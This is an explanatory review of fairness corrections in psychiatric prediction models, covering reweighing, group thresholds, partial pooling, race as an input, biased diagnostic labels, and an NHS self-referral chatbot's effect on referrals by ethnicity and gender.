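Before weighting, 15% of the white women and 5% of the Black women have a diagnosis. After weighting, the rate is 11% in both groups, so treating race, or a proxy for it, as a sign of depression no longer improves the model's predictions.

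Now suppose that 15% of both groups really have depression, and clinicians missed it in 40 of the 60 Black women who have it. Reweighing makes the 20 recognized women count as 44, but the other 40 are still labeled healthy. It also lowers the depression rate among white women in the data from the correct 15% to 11%. If clinicians mainly recognized depression in Black women who already had a psychiatric diagnosis, the model will learn to rely on that history and may miss depression in people without it.

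### Reweighing and postpartum depression

*Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (2024) says that only a handful of psychiatric studies had tried to counteract bias in their models. One of the largest, *Comparison of Methods to Reduce Bias From Clinical Prediction Models* (2021), used the records of 573,634 women covered by Medicaid, the American public insurance program for people with low incomes. After adjustment for other risks, the odds of having a recorded diagnosis of postpartum depression were 2.06 times as high for white women as for Black women.

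The table shows results for a logistic regression. Disparate impact here is the rate at which the model flags Black women divided by the rate at which it flags white women, so 1 means equal rates.

| Version of the model | Disparate impact | Sensitivity for Black women minus sensitivity for white women |
|---|---:|---:|
| Original | 0.31 | −19 points |
| Race removed | 0.61 | −5 points |
| Reweighed | 0.79 | +2 points |

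Reweighing removed most of the gap in flagging and all of the gap in measured sensitivity. But the sensitivity measure includes only women with a recorded diagnosis, so it excludes those whose depression clinicians overlooked.

*Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* (2024) used questionnaire scores as the label instead of recorded diagnoses, and the difference ran in the opposite direction. Among 19,430 patients at a Los Angeles hospital, the odds of screening positive on the PHQ-9 were 1.47 times as high for patients from racial and ethnic minorities as for non-Hispanic white patients. On a questionnaire designed for new mothers, they were 1.38 times as high. Before reweighing, the models flagged minority patients more often, by an average of 24 percentage points. Reweighing cut this gap to 2 points, and the average AUC stayed between 0.60 and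 0.64.

For the same illness, reweighing thus raised the relative flagging rate of Black women in one study and lowered that of minority women in the other. Differences between the patients may explain part of this contrast, but the method equalizes the groups regardless of which one the label marks more often. In Los Angeles, this may have removed a real difference between the groups. *Evaluating Bias-Mitigated Predictive Models of Perinatal Mood and Anxiety Disorders* cites depression rates as high as 38% among low-income and minority women, compared with about 13% among new mothers in rich countries.

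The original Los Angeles models also seem to have exaggerated the difference. An odds ratio of 1.47 can't correspond to a gap of more than 10 percentage points, and the models' gap was 24 points, although that figure averages groups of very different sizes. A developer might reasonably want to remove the exaggeration and keep the rest of the difference, but ordinary reweighing removes both.

In *Preparing for the bedside*, Liu, Joly and colleagues (2024) tried to allow for missed diagnoses. In 2019, 9.8% of the new mothers in their hospital's data had recorded postpartum depression. They thought this reflected how many were treated, not how many were ill, so for two of the five corrections they tested, they calculated weights from a published estimate of 1 in 7. In the invented dataset, this would raise the weight of the Black women whose depression was recognized from 2.2 to 2.9, but it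 would not identify any of the women whom clinicians missed.

Liu and colleagues left race out of their final model, partly because this gave the best balance of accuracy and fairness in their data. The software would also show clinicians the main factors behind each prediction, and the hospital's reviewers doubted that clinicians could interpret race correctly or act on it. In the Medicaid data, however, removing race had worked less well than reweighing, so neither method is reliably better.

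### Reweighing and sedative prescriptions

In *Bias Discovery in Machine Learning Models for Mental Health*, Mosteiro, Kuiper and colleagues (2022) applied reweighing to data from 3,192 psychiatric admissions in Utrecht. Their models predicted whether a patient would receive benzodiazepines, a group of addictive sedatives, after the first two weeks in hospital. For the logistic regression, reweighing raised the disparate impact between women and men from 0.79 to 0.87. The average difference in error rates shrank from 4.6 percentage points to 0.3, and balanced accuracy fell only slightly, from 83.4% to 83.0%.

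They also penalized the model during training for predictions that depended on sex. This moved the ratio to 0.89, slightly closer to 1 than reweighing the data did, but balanced accuracy fell to 79.3%, a larger drop than with reweighing.

The results are harder to interpret clinically. Mosteiro and colleagues treat men as the favored group but do not explain whether receiving sedatives or avoiding them is the favorable outcome. Equal error rates also can't show whether doctors gave sedatives too readily to one sex. The researchers present the study as a demonstration and warn against applying fairness methods blindly in health care.

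### Balancing men and women in speech data

Bailey and Plumbley (2020), in *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features*, used 107 training recordings from the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, apparently the same interviews that Yang and colleagues later studied. Depression was more common among the women (39%) than among the men (22%), so a model could gain some accuracy just by recognizing a woman's voice. Bailey and Plumbley discarded recordings at random until 14 remained for each combination of sex and depression status.

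They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct and has a maximum of 1. In two models that used mel-spectrograms, which show how a sound's energy is spread across frequencies over time, the overall score fell from about 0.63 to 0.54 in one and 0.55 in the other. The scores of four models that worked directly from the sound wave changed much less, by between −0.03 and +0.02. Bailey and Plumbley suggest that the mel-spectrogram models had been using sex as a shortcut.

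Balancing improved the score for depressed men in five of the six models but lowered it for depressed women in all six. These scores came from only five depressed men and seven depressed women, so a single person could change them noticeably.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Gender Bias in Depression Detection via Counterfactual Inference*, repeated the comparison with newer models and two other corrections. The first correction added artificial cases made by blending real ones. The second trained a separate model to predict depression from sex alone, then subtracted its contribution from the final prediction. The test set contained 24 women and 23 men, with seven depressed people of each sex. The counts in the table are calculated from the paper's published scores for one of the two models.

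| Correction | Women flagged | Men flagged | Depressed women found | Depressed men found | Correct, of 47 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 11 | 4 | 5 | 2 | 32 |
| Discarding recordings | 7 | 7 | 3 | 3 | 31 |
| Adding blended cases | 10 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 32 |
| Subtracting the effect of sex | 6 | 8 | 3 | 4 | 33 |

Discarding recordings made the flagging rates almost equal because the first model detected one more depressed man and two fewer depressed women. The second model's detections changed by the same numbers. With blended cases, each model detected one more depressed man and no fewer depressed women, which is encouraging but could easily be chance.

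Hu and colleagues prefer their own method, which subtracts the effect of sex, partly because it was the most accurate. In this model, it classified one more person correctly than no correction did. It also shifted the model from flagging women too often to flagging men too often, though to a lesser degree, and the flagging rates for men and women were about as unequal as they were with blended cases.

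### Editing the text of children's notes

When the data are clinical notes, developers can also change the words in them. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* tested this at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. The researchers trained language models to predict from earlier notes whether a child would receive an anxiety diagnosis, with a separate model for each of five ages. They matched every child who had the diagnosis with a child of the same age and sex who didn't have it.

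Girls made up 49% of the children on average, and half of each sex had anxiety, so the data already had the balance that reweighing is meant to create. The models still missed anxiety in girls more often than in boys, by 9 percentage points on average.

Boys' notes were about 540 words longer than girls', and more of them came from specialist departments such as neurology, while girls' notes came mostly from general, developmental and behavioral pediatrics. The researchers tried two edits to the training notes. One replaced names and pronouns with neutral versions such as "person1" and "they". The other removed the 20% of sentences with the least distinctive words, where a distinctive word is one that appears often in that note and rarely in others.

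The gap widened slightly when only names and pronouns were made neutral. Removing uninformative sentences narrowed it by 27%, according to the paper, while removing sentences at random had no consistent effect. The 27% is an average, and results differed greatly between ages.

| Age | Boys missed, before and after removing sentences | Girls missed, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
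| 5 | 24% → 34% | 37% → 36% | 13 → 2 points |
| 8 | 58% → 42% | 62% → 42% | 4 → 0 points |
| 10 | 28% → 27% | 36% → 41% | 8 → 14 points |
| 12 | 28% → 39% | 36% → 48% | 8 → 9 points |
| 15 | 42% → 36% | 55% → 43% | 13 → 7 points |

At age 5, the gap nearly closed because the model missed more boys, with no improvement for girls. At 10, the gap grew. At 15, the model missed fewer children of both sexes, but false alarms rose from 26% to 44% for boys and from 24% to 35% for girls. The models were right only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and each change to the notes greatly shifted their balance between misses and false alarms. The experiment is stronger evidence that equal numbers of boys and girls were not enough than that editing the notes solved the problem.

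### A larger sample repeats the same errors

Collecting more records reduces random error but leaves systematic error unchanged. In the earlier example of wrong labels, clinicians recorded schizophrenia in 18% of a group in which 10% had it. If a developer estimates the true rate from *n* such records, the average squared error is

bias² + *p*(1 − *p*) / *n*

where *p* is the recorded rate, 0.18, and the bias is 0.08. Only the second term shrinks as *n* grows. With 1,000 records, the 95% interval runs from about 15.6% to 20.4%. With 100,000, it runs from 17.8% to 18.2%. Neither includes the true rate, and the larger sample gives the developer more confidence in the wrong answer.

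Accurate interviews with 200 randomly chosen members of the group would typically give an estimate within about 2 percentage points of the truth, while an estimate from the records would be off by 8 points, however many records there were. A developer with money for either would do better to pay for the interviews, provided the interviewers do not repeat the clinicians' mistakes.

Recruiting more people from a neglected group reduces bias most when the labels are accurate, as in speech recognition. In psychiatry, accurate labels are often scarcer than participants. According to *Large Language Models for Mental Health Prediction*, trained clinicians provided the labels in only 17 of 201 studies. Most of the others used their own methods, such as searching posts for keywords, or did not explain where the labels came from.

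### The cost of collecting better data

Diverse data are expensive to collect, particularly for tools that follow people through their phones. Adler, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *A call for open data to develop mental health digital biomarkers* that clinics mostly recruit their own patients, who live nearby and are already in care. In one study they cite, people with schizophrenia were asked ten questions three times a week for a year, or about 1,560 questions each. To keep participants from dropping out, researchers often pay them or limit studies to between two weeks and three months, but studies this short can miss seasonal changes in mood and behavior.

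Adler and colleagues propose that clinics around the world pool their data, with identifying details removed, in an open repository. Ten cases from each of 20 clinics would make 200, enough to test a model for a group that no single clinic could study. Researchers who found that a model worked badly in their community could publish the result, and funders could pay for improvements. But Adler and colleagues acknowledge that the plan depends on someone paying to collect data from the missing groups, and that pooling would not remove biases that come from health care itself.

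Pooling also makes privacy harder to protect. Location records can reveal who a person is even without a name, and exposure could seriously harm someone whose data show mental illness or drug use. Demographic details add to the risk, and they often make the people developers most need to include the easiest to identify. A small clinic, for example, may have only one Korean woman in her sixties.

The editorial suggests that a repository could accept only less revealing data, such as sleep and activity, and require researchers to complete training and disclose their purpose before they get access. It also suggests federated learning, in which each clinic or phone keeps its own data and sends only updates to a shared model, and differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person took part. The noise distorts the data most for small groups, because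 an error of five people changes a count of 190 by 3% and a count of ten by half.

Researchers who use social media data avoid most of the costs of recruitment, but users rarely have a chance to consent. Someone who posts about a bad week has not agreed to take part in a study of depression. Asking for consent solves that problem but can make the sample less representative, because the people who refuse may differ from those who agree.

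Distrust can have the same effect. People who have experienced detention or misdiagnosis, or who know psychiatry's racial history, have good reason to refuse to take part. Payment may persuade some of them, but it doesn't address their concern about who will use the data and for what. Giving participants a say in those decisions, and the right to withdraw, addresses that concern more directly.

Researchers can at least avoid excluding participants who withhold some information. The Los Angeles team kept patients who declined to give their race, because those patients' reasons for declining might be systematic.

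## Should each group have its own model or threshold?

A separate model for each group is rarely practical in psychiatry, because most groups have too few cases to train one. Separate thresholds need less data, and in some experiments they have narrowed the gaps in error rates between groups with a modest loss of accuracy. Either approach can correct for a real difference in how an illness presents in a group. But if clinicians have often misdiagnosed that group, a model trained only on its cases will reproduce their mistakes more closely than a shared model would.

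### From one shared model to several

A simple logistic regression that predicts depression from phone data might have one feature:

log odds of depression = *a* + *b* × variety of places visited

Here *a* sets the starting level of risk and *b* is the effect of the feature. Developers can let groups differ in several ways.

| Approach | What can differ between groups |
|---|---|
| Pooled model | Nothing |
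| Group term | The starting level, *a* |
| Interactions | The effect of chosen features, *b*, as well |
| Partial pooling | Both, but the model pulls each group's estimates toward the average |
| Separate models | Everything, because each model learns from one group alone |
| Separate thresholds | Only the predicted risk at which the clinic acts |

In the phone study by Adler and colleagues, dividing time evenly among many places was associated with less depression in one middle-income group (*b* about −0.34 per standard deviation) and more in the poorest group (*b* about +0.35). A pooled model trained on equal numbers from both groups would estimate *b* close to zero, so the feature would add almost nothing to its predictions. A group term would not help, because it shifts every prediction in a group by the same amount, but an interaction between group and feature could capture both effects.

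A group term can also make a model look better than it is. If the other coefficients stay the same, adding a constant to the score of everyone in a group does not change their order, so the AUC within the group does not improve. The overall AUC can still rise, because the model now ranks the higher-risk group above the lower-risk one. *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, a study of suicide prediction, expects slightly lower AUCs within groups than in the whole population for this reason. The overall AUC does not always rise, however. In *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data*, the model underestimated risk for Black patients and overestimated it for Asian patients, but adding race and ethnicity left the AUC at 0.74 and did not improve calibration.

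Interactions between group and each feature need far more data, because with 20 features and five groups they add 80 coefficients. *Machine learning for suicide risk prediction in children and adolescents* included 180 patients with a suicide attempt, of whom 25 were Black and two were Asian. The researchers tried interactions between pairs of predictors and dropped them because the predictions got worse.

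Separate models make the shortage of data worse. *Correlates of suicide risk among Black and White adults* fitted one regression to Black clients and another to white clients, all of them people in the criminal justice system with mental health or substance use disorders. A rating of the client's behavioral health needs had an odds ratio for suicide risk of 9.84 for Black clients (95% interval 5.43 to 17.83) and 8.68 for white clients (7.05 to 10.70). Judging by the widths of those intervals, the white clients' data contained about eight times as much information about this effect. The difference between the two estimates is well within what chance could produce, and combining them would give about 8.8, with an interval from 7.2 to 10.7. For this predictor, using a separate model made the estimate for Black clients much less certain and had no benefit.

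Some evidence, however, supports group-specific models. *Application of Natural Language Processing (NLP) in Detecting and Preventing Suicide Ideation*, a review, describes a study that used written accounts of violent deaths in 37 American states and aimed to classify deaths whose intent officials had left undetermined. Models that used race-specific accounts were significantly better at identifying suicides among Black people. If that result holds up, group-specific models could help correct the death records that suicide prediction models are trained on.

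### Partial pooling

Partial pooling is a compromise between a shared estimate and a separate one. Suppose a developer wants to know a group's average PHQ-9 score and has data from *n* of its members. The group's own average is noisy when *n* is small. The average across all groups is stable but ignores what is particular to this one. Partial pooling combines them, and the weight on the group's own data is

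weight = *n* / (*n* + *k*)

where *k* is the variance within groups divided by the variance between groups. The formula follows from comparing two sources of error. An average of *n* people has a sampling variance equal to the within-group variance divided by *n*, while the overall average misses the group's true value by an amount that depends on the between-group variance. The noisier source gets less weight.

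If scores have a standard deviation of 5 within each group, and the groups' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.5, then *k* is 25/0.25 = 100. The table shows the result for a group whose own average is 7.2 when the overall average is 6.0.

| People from the group | Weight on their own data | Combined estimate |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 0.09 | 6.1 |
| 50 | 0.33 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 6.6 |
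| 900 | 0.90 | 7.1 |

If the groups differed more, with a standard deviation of 1 between their true averages, *k* would fall to 25 and 50 people would get a weight of two-thirds.

The same idea works for a model's coefficients. A multilevel model can estimate the effect of a predictor such as poor sleep in each group and pull the estimates for small groups toward the average effect. As in an audit, the number of people with the outcome is what matters, so a model can learn little about what precedes a suicide attempt from a thousand patients with only two attempts among them.

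This makes the estimates more accurate on average over many groups, but less accurate for small groups that really are unusual. If the true average in the example is 7.2, a sample of 50 people will typically give a combined estimate of 6.4, which understates the group's symptoms. The developer also has to estimate the variance between groups from the groups in the data. That is hard with three or four ethnic categories and nearly impossible with two sexes, so choosing *k* in those cases is largely a matter of judgment.

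### Separate thresholds on one score

A clinic can instead keep one model and set a different risk threshold for acting in each group. The table shows an invented, roughly calibrated model for 1,000 women and 1,000 men.

| Risk the model gives | Women | Women with depression | Men | Men with depression |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 200 | 60 | 60 | 18 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 120 | 12 |
| 2–3% | 600 | 20 | 820 | 20 |

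If the clinic flags everyone with a risk of at least 30%, it finds 60% of women with depression and 36% of men with depression. Lowering the threshold for men to 10% raises the share found among men with depression to 60%, but also increases false alarms among men from 42 to 150.

A man with a 10% risk now gets a follow-up interview, and a woman with the same risk does not. If the model's risk estimates are correct, the clinic will struggle to justify this to her. The difference is easier to justify if the model underestimates men's risk, perhaps because clinicians overlooked depression in the men whose records were used to train it. A man with a predicted risk of 10% could then have a true risk of 20%, and the lower threshold would help ensure that men are treated more like equally ill women.

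### What corrections cost in accuracy

The largest comparison in psychiatry is *Fairness and bias correction in machine learning for depression prediction* (Dang, Cascarano and colleagues, 2024). They predicted depression in four datasets: 911 young Americans, many with a history or risk of maltreatment; 4,184 French students; 36,259 participants in a US national survey; and 461,033 in the UK Biobank. They tested five corrections, including reweighing, removing group membership from the features, and a threshold method of their own. Their method keeps the standard threshold except for groups with lower sensitivity than the whole population, whose thresholds it changes until the gap disappears in the training data.

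In Dang and colleagues' comparison, group thresholds gave the best result in 18 of 32 combinations of model, dataset and characteristic, and reweighing in 12. Removing the group from the features was never best. This ranking depends on a score that gave balanced accuracy four times the weight of equal sensitivity. Dang and colleagues also designed the group-threshold method themselves, which raises a group's sensitivity by accepting more false alarms in that group. They think this suits primary care, where a flag leads to further evaluation, but prefer methods such as reweighing for specialist services, which have to ration treatment.

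*Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments* tried separate thresholds on a much smaller scale, with video interviews of 73 people. The models used facial expression, voice, words and a heart rate estimated from the video to distinguish 51 people with a mental health condition from 22 without one. The researchers then chose thresholds for each sex, race, age group and education level to make error rates as equal as possible.

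Two other teams changed how the model learns. Zanna, Sridhar and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Reducing Multitask Learning on Mental Health Prediction*, used heart recordings from hospital workers to predict whether each worker's anxiety would be above that worker's own average. They trained a network to predict anxiety and a demographic characteristic together, saved 20 versions of it, and kept the one whose predictions of the characteristic were most uncertain relative to its predictions of anxiety. They hoped this version would rely less on features linked to the group.

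The most recent work is *Fairness-Aware Machine Learning for Predicting Recovery and Dropout in NHS Talking Therapies*, a conference abstract by Shipman and Ushakova (2026). They used records from 33,341 patients in England's public talking therapy service to predict who would drop out and who would recover. Their training algorithm penalized the model for differences in sensitivity between groups and adjusted the penalty during training.

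| Study and correction | Gap between groups | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dang and colleagues, reweighing by income in the US survey | Sensitivity gap fell from 25 to 9 points | Balanced accuracy was 0.72 before correction, with no substantial loss |
| *Evaluating and mitigating unfairness in multimodal remote mental health assessments*, separate thresholds | Error rates became more equal for every characteristic | F1 score fell by 0.06 on average |
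| Zanna and colleagues, multitask learning | Gaps fell to zero for age, income, ethnicity and US birth | Accuracy fell from 57.5% to between 43.4% and 54.4% |
| Shipman and Ushakova, penalty during training | Gaps fell by up to 84% for age, about 50% for gender and 40% for ethnicity | AUC was 0.65 to 0.75 before and 0.64 to 0.74 after |

The perfect result in the multitask study is the least convincing. When the researchers corrected for ethnicity, accuracy was 43.4% and the F1 score, averaged over anxious and non-anxious cases, was 0.303. A model that gave every patient the same answer would have exactly that F1 score at that accuracy, and it would show no gaps between groups. The F1 scores for the other three characteristics are somewhat higher than a model like that would produce, but gaps of exactly zero in every test suggest that those models barely distinguished between people either.

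The new thresholds may have had a milder effect in the video interviews, making the models less informative for everyone. That would explain why error rates became more equal even for characteristics that the researchers had not tried to correct, while the F1 score fell. The technique can also flag some people at random to make both error rates match, so two people from the same group with the same score may get different results.

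The Talking Therapies result is more promising because the model ranked patients almost as well as before. The original gaps in sensitivity were more than 40 points between age groups and 30 between ethnic groups. An 84% cut would leave an age gap of about 6 points, but a 40% cut would leave a large ethnic gap of about 18. The abstract does not report whether the gaps narrowed because the model found more patients in groups where it had missed more or fewer in the others, and the AUC cannot show which happened because it ignores the cutoff. The service also defines recovery by questionnaire scores, so a night worker whose PHQ-9 score includes points for lost sleep could get better and still not count as recovered.

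Sample size matters too. In Dang and colleagues' smallest dataset, which covered young Americans, sex was the model's most important feature, and sensitivity was 41 points higher for women than for men. Every correction method clearly lowered accuracy. The UK Biobank had 143 features and about 500 times as many people, and the sensitivity gap there was only 11 points before any correction.

### Combinations of groups, and people who fit none

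A model can perform equally well for women and men, and for Black and white patients, but still perform poorly for Black women. Suppose 100 people in each of four groups have depression, and the model correctly identifies the number shown for each group.

| | Men found | Women found |
|---|---:|---:|
| Black | 80 | 40 |
| White | 40 | 80 |

Sensitivity is 60% for men, women, Black patients and white patients, so an auditor who checked race and sex separately would find no difference.

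*Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* (Lett, Shahbandegan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether correcting for combinations of race or ethnicity and gender reduces error more than correcting for each separately. The models predicted which emergency patients a hospital would admit, not psychiatric outcomes. In data from 160,016 visits to a Boston hospital, the average error in predicted risk within combined groups was 8.3 percentage points. Correcting for each characteristic separately lowered it to 7.4 points, and correcting for combinations lowered it to 6.5. With a different method, the share of admissions that the model missed fell from 14.2% to 13.2% with separate correction and to 12.5% with combined correction. The overall AUC changed by no more than 0.01.

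Those gains are real but small, and they came from a dataset far larger than most in psychiatry. Two sexes, six ethnic groups, four age bands and three income levels make 144 combinations. A dataset with 1,000 cases of depression would have about seven cases per combination on average, and many combinations would have none.

Lett and colleagues' calibration method ignored any group that made up less than 0.1% of the sample. At the children's hospital they also studied, the cutoff was about 22 visits. American Indian and Alaska Native children accounted for 28 visits, so after a split by sex, at least one of the two groups was too small for the algorithm to correct. The study of video interviews required at least five people in a group, so it left two Hispanic participants, four whose race was recorded as "other" and two non-binary people out of the relevant comparisons. These results don't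 show whether the tools work for people in these groups.

Separate models and thresholds also force a clinic to put every patient in a category. A patient with a Black mother and a white father could get a different result depending on which box a receptionist ticks. In *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*, Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) argue against separate models by race because racial and ethnic categories overlap and have no clear boundaries, and because a model for each one can suggest that differences are biological when they come from people's circumstances. Their own models, which predicted who would stop taking medication for opioid addiction, overestimated the risk for Black patients. The corrections they tried narrowed some gaps but often raised error rates for other groups or lowered overall performance.

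People who do not give their ethnicity also need a threshold. In the UK Biobank, Dang and colleagues found the lowest sensitivity among participants who did not know their ethnicity or preferred not to give it, though chance may explain the difference. A clinic could give these patients the standard threshold, but this would penalize people for not answering if their group has a lower threshold.

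For very small groups, partial pooling is usually the best option, since it uses the group's data without relying on them too heavily. But it cannot show that the model works for the group. A developer who has only five cases from a group should report that performance is unknown, and a clinic can then have a clinician assess patients from that group whatever their score.

### The dispute over race as an input

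American medicine has been removing race from its formulas for several years. *Use of Race in Clinical Diagnosis and Decision Making* (2021), a brief from the health policy research organization KFF, gives the main objection, which is that race is a social and political category and corresponds poorly to genetic ancestry, even for diseases that are more common with certain ancestries. KFF's update, *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (November 2026), reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions have moved away from race-based tools.

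The best-documented example is an equation that estimates kidney function from a blood test. Older versions gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same result, which made their kidneys look healthier. According to Mass General Brigham, a hospital group, this contributed to delays in seeing specialists and joining the transplant waiting list. In 2021, national guidelines dropped race from the equations used for transplant listing, and a later policy required transplant programs to credit Black candidates with the waiting time they had lost. Boston Medical Center reports that more than 21,000 candidates gained an average of 1.7 years and that the change was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings of Black candidates. Change has been slower in ordinary care, where *From Equation to Equity* (McGovern, 2026) describes uneven adoption of the race-free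 equation across health systems.

Defenders of race as an input argue that removing it can make tools less precise and that race helps doctors tailor care. The Digital Medicine Society, which advises health systems on removing race from their tools, responds that broad racial categories are a crude way to tailor care, and that tools should use the specific clinical and social factors that matter. In psychiatry, that would mean asking about night work, discrimination or missed meals instead of using race or income as a proxy for them. This is sound advice when records include those factors, but most psychiatric records do not.

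The objection about precision is partly right even in the kidney example. In the 2021 study that introduced the new equation, Lesley Inker and colleagues compared it with direct measurements of kidney function. The old equation overestimated function in Black participants by a median of 3.7 units, and the new one underestimated it by 3.6. Overestimating delays a transplant, while underestimating brings a patient to a specialist sooner, so the decision depended on which error does more harm as well as on accuracy.

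Psychiatrists can't make the same comparison because they have no direct measurement to show whether a race term brings predictions closer to the truth or only closer to what clinicians wrote. Removing race leaves its proxies in place, and it was never the best correction in the depression datasets. Race-based tools can also stay in use after the arguments for them have failed. The California Health Care Foundation points out that coordinated change is difficult because clinicians, vendors, specialty societies and payers share responsibility for these tools. It also warns that AI could spread existing biases more widely.

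A developer can use race without making it an input to the model. Auditors need it to compare error rates, and a penalty like the one in the Talking Therapies study requires it only during training. With separate thresholds, however, the clinic has to know each patient's group every time it uses the tool.

The law treats these uses differently too. Zanna and colleagues note that some jurisdictions do not allow different models for different protected groups. In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bars organizations that receive federal money from discriminating by race, so a clinic that used race-specific thresholds to decide who got care could face a legal challenge even if it meant to help. A 2024 federal rule under the Affordable Care Act does not ban race as an input, but it requires health care organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use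 characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk of discrimination.

The European Union's data protection law prohibits processing data on health or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or the provision of health care. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if other data would not be enough and they follow strict safeguards. This permission covers work on the model more clearly than a clinic's use of each patient's ethnicity to choose a threshold. The European Commission proposed changes to the provision in November 2025, so the text may have changed since.

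### Correcting a measurement or copying a mistake

Group-specific modelling is most useful when a feature measures groups differently but the label is accurate for all of them. Suppose Black women score one point lower on the GAD-7 than equally anxious white women, and the label comes from careful interviews that are equally accurate for both. A group term will add the missing point back, and the model will identify more of the Black women who are anxious. Similar corrections could work for a wearable that reads heart rate less accurately on dark skin, or for a voice model that mistakes a woman's normal pitch for a sign of depression.

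If the label is another GAD-7 score, the same group term does harm. Black women have lower scores even though they are not less anxious, so the term makes the model wrongly predict less anxiety for them.

Wrong diagnoses have the same effect. In the earlier example, schizophrenia was equally common in two groups of equal size, but clinicians wrongly diagnosed it more often in group B. The table compares a pooled model that isn't given any information about a patient's group with a separate model for each group.

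| | True rate | Recorded rate | Average prediction, pooled model | Average prediction, separate models |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group A | 10% | 10.8% | 14.4% | 10.8% |
| Group B | 10% | 18% | 14.4% | 18% |

Separate models match the records perfectly and would score best on any test that uses those records. But they also move the prediction for group B from 4.4 to 8 points above the truth. Group A benefits because its predictions no longer reflect the mistakes clinicians made in group B.

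Separate thresholds can't correct biased labels. If a developer sets them to equalize sensitivity, a patient misdiagnosed with the condition still counts as a case the model should find. Partial pooling reduces the problem for small groups by pulling their estimates toward the average, but a group's biased labels get more weight as its data grow. With *k* = 100 and 900 patients, nine-tenths of the estimate comes from the group's own records, including the errors.

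Adding the group improves the fit to the labels in both the good case and the bad one, so the developer needs an independent standard to tell them apart. Accurate interviews with a random sample of group B would show a true rate near 10% and rule out the separate model's 18%. If the interviews had found 18% instead, the pooled model would have been wrong, and a separate model would have served patients in group B better.

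## Do digital tools in use narrow or widen the gaps in care?

A digital tool can narrow a gap in care even if it makes more errors for one group, provided it helps that group more than existing care does. The best evidence of narrowing comes from a self-referral chatbot in England. Referrals rose most among Asian, Black and non-binary people, but it is not known whether more of them recovered. A tool's effect also depends on how staff respond to it. In one experiment, biased advice changed people's decisions when it was worded as an instruction but not as a description.

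### Why the comparison is existing care

An audit usually compares a model's errors across groups, but care without the model is imperfect too. *Prevalence of common mental disorders and treatment receipt* found that Black people in England were the least likely to receive treatment for common mental disorders, and that the gap grew between 2007 and 2014. In four South London boroughs, *Variations by ethnicity in referral and treatment pathways for IAPT service users* found that minority groups were less likely than White British people to refer themselves for talking therapy. Most of these groups were also less likely to be assessed after a referral, or treated after an assessment.

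Suppose 100 white and 100 Black patients at a clinic have depression, and clinicians treat 60 of the white patients and 40 of the Black patients. A new tool screens the rest. It flags 28 of the 40 untreated white patients (70%) and 36 of the 60 untreated Black patients (60%).

| | White patients treated | Black patients treated | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without the tool | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| With the tool, if everyone it flags gets treatment | 88 | 76 | 12 |
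| With the tool, if 90% of flagged white patients and 50% of flagged Black patients get treatment | 85 | 58 | 27 |

An auditor would find the same 10-point gap in the tool's sensitivity in both of the last two rows. But the tool narrows the treatment gap in one row and widens it in the other, because the clinic acts differently after the tool flags a patient.

### A self-referral chatbot in England

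Most patients of NHS Talking Therapies, a public service in England, refer themselves. Limbic Access, a chatbot on some of the service's websites, guides people through the referral. It collects their details and their answers to the PHQ-9 and GAD-7, and adds these to the record for the clinician who will assess them.

Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment*, compared 14 services that introduced the chatbot with 14 similar services that used an online form. They counted about 129,400 referrals in the three months before and after each launch. The table shows the results from the final version, published in 2024. Those results appear in *Assessment report overview of digital front door technologies* (2025) by NICE, the body that advises the health service on which treatments and technologies to use, and in an independent assessment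 by Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment*.

| Patients | Change in referrals, chatbot services | Change in referrals, other services | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All | +15% | +6% | 1.10 (1.08–1.13) |
| Asian | +39% | +8% | 1.29 (1.16–1.42) |
| Black | +40% | +4% | 1.35 (1.18–1.55) |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% | 2.95 (2.07–4.21) |

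The published total increase of 15% may be an underestimate. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* lists counts for the chatbot services of 30,690 before and 36,070 after, which is a 17.5% increase. The 15% figure may have come from dividing the increase by the later count instead of the earlier one.

The non-binary result is the largest and the least certain. The width of its interval suggests only about 100 non-binary people had referred themselves to the chatbot services in the earlier period. The chatbot also asks about gender, so some of the rise could come from better recording. Better recording is less likely to explain the ethnic differences. If the chatbot had mainly filled in missing ethnicities, recorded referrals of white people should have risen faster than referrals overall, but in the 2023 version they rose by 15%.

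Services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, so those that did may have differed from the others in ways the matching missed. Five of the six authors worked for Limbic, the chatbot's maker, and held shares in it, and the sixth was a paid consultant. The referral counts come from national statistics, which limits how far these financial interests could have affected them, but the authors still chose the comparison services and the analysis.

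It is less clear why the chatbot attracted more people from minority groups. Habicht and colleagues used software to sort 42,332 comments from people who had completed a referral. Gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than other users did, and Asian and Black users more often wrote that the process had made them realize they needed help. But the comments averaged only 51 characters, and people who gave up partway left none. Sin (2024) also points out in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* that the ordinary online form involved no human either.

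Sin's main objection is that more referrals do not necessarily mean better outcomes. If minority patients remain less likely to be assessed and then treated, as in South London, much of the gain in referrals could be lost at those later stages. Habicht and colleagues found no sign that the chatbot reduced the share of people assessed or lengthened waits, but they checked this only for all patients together.

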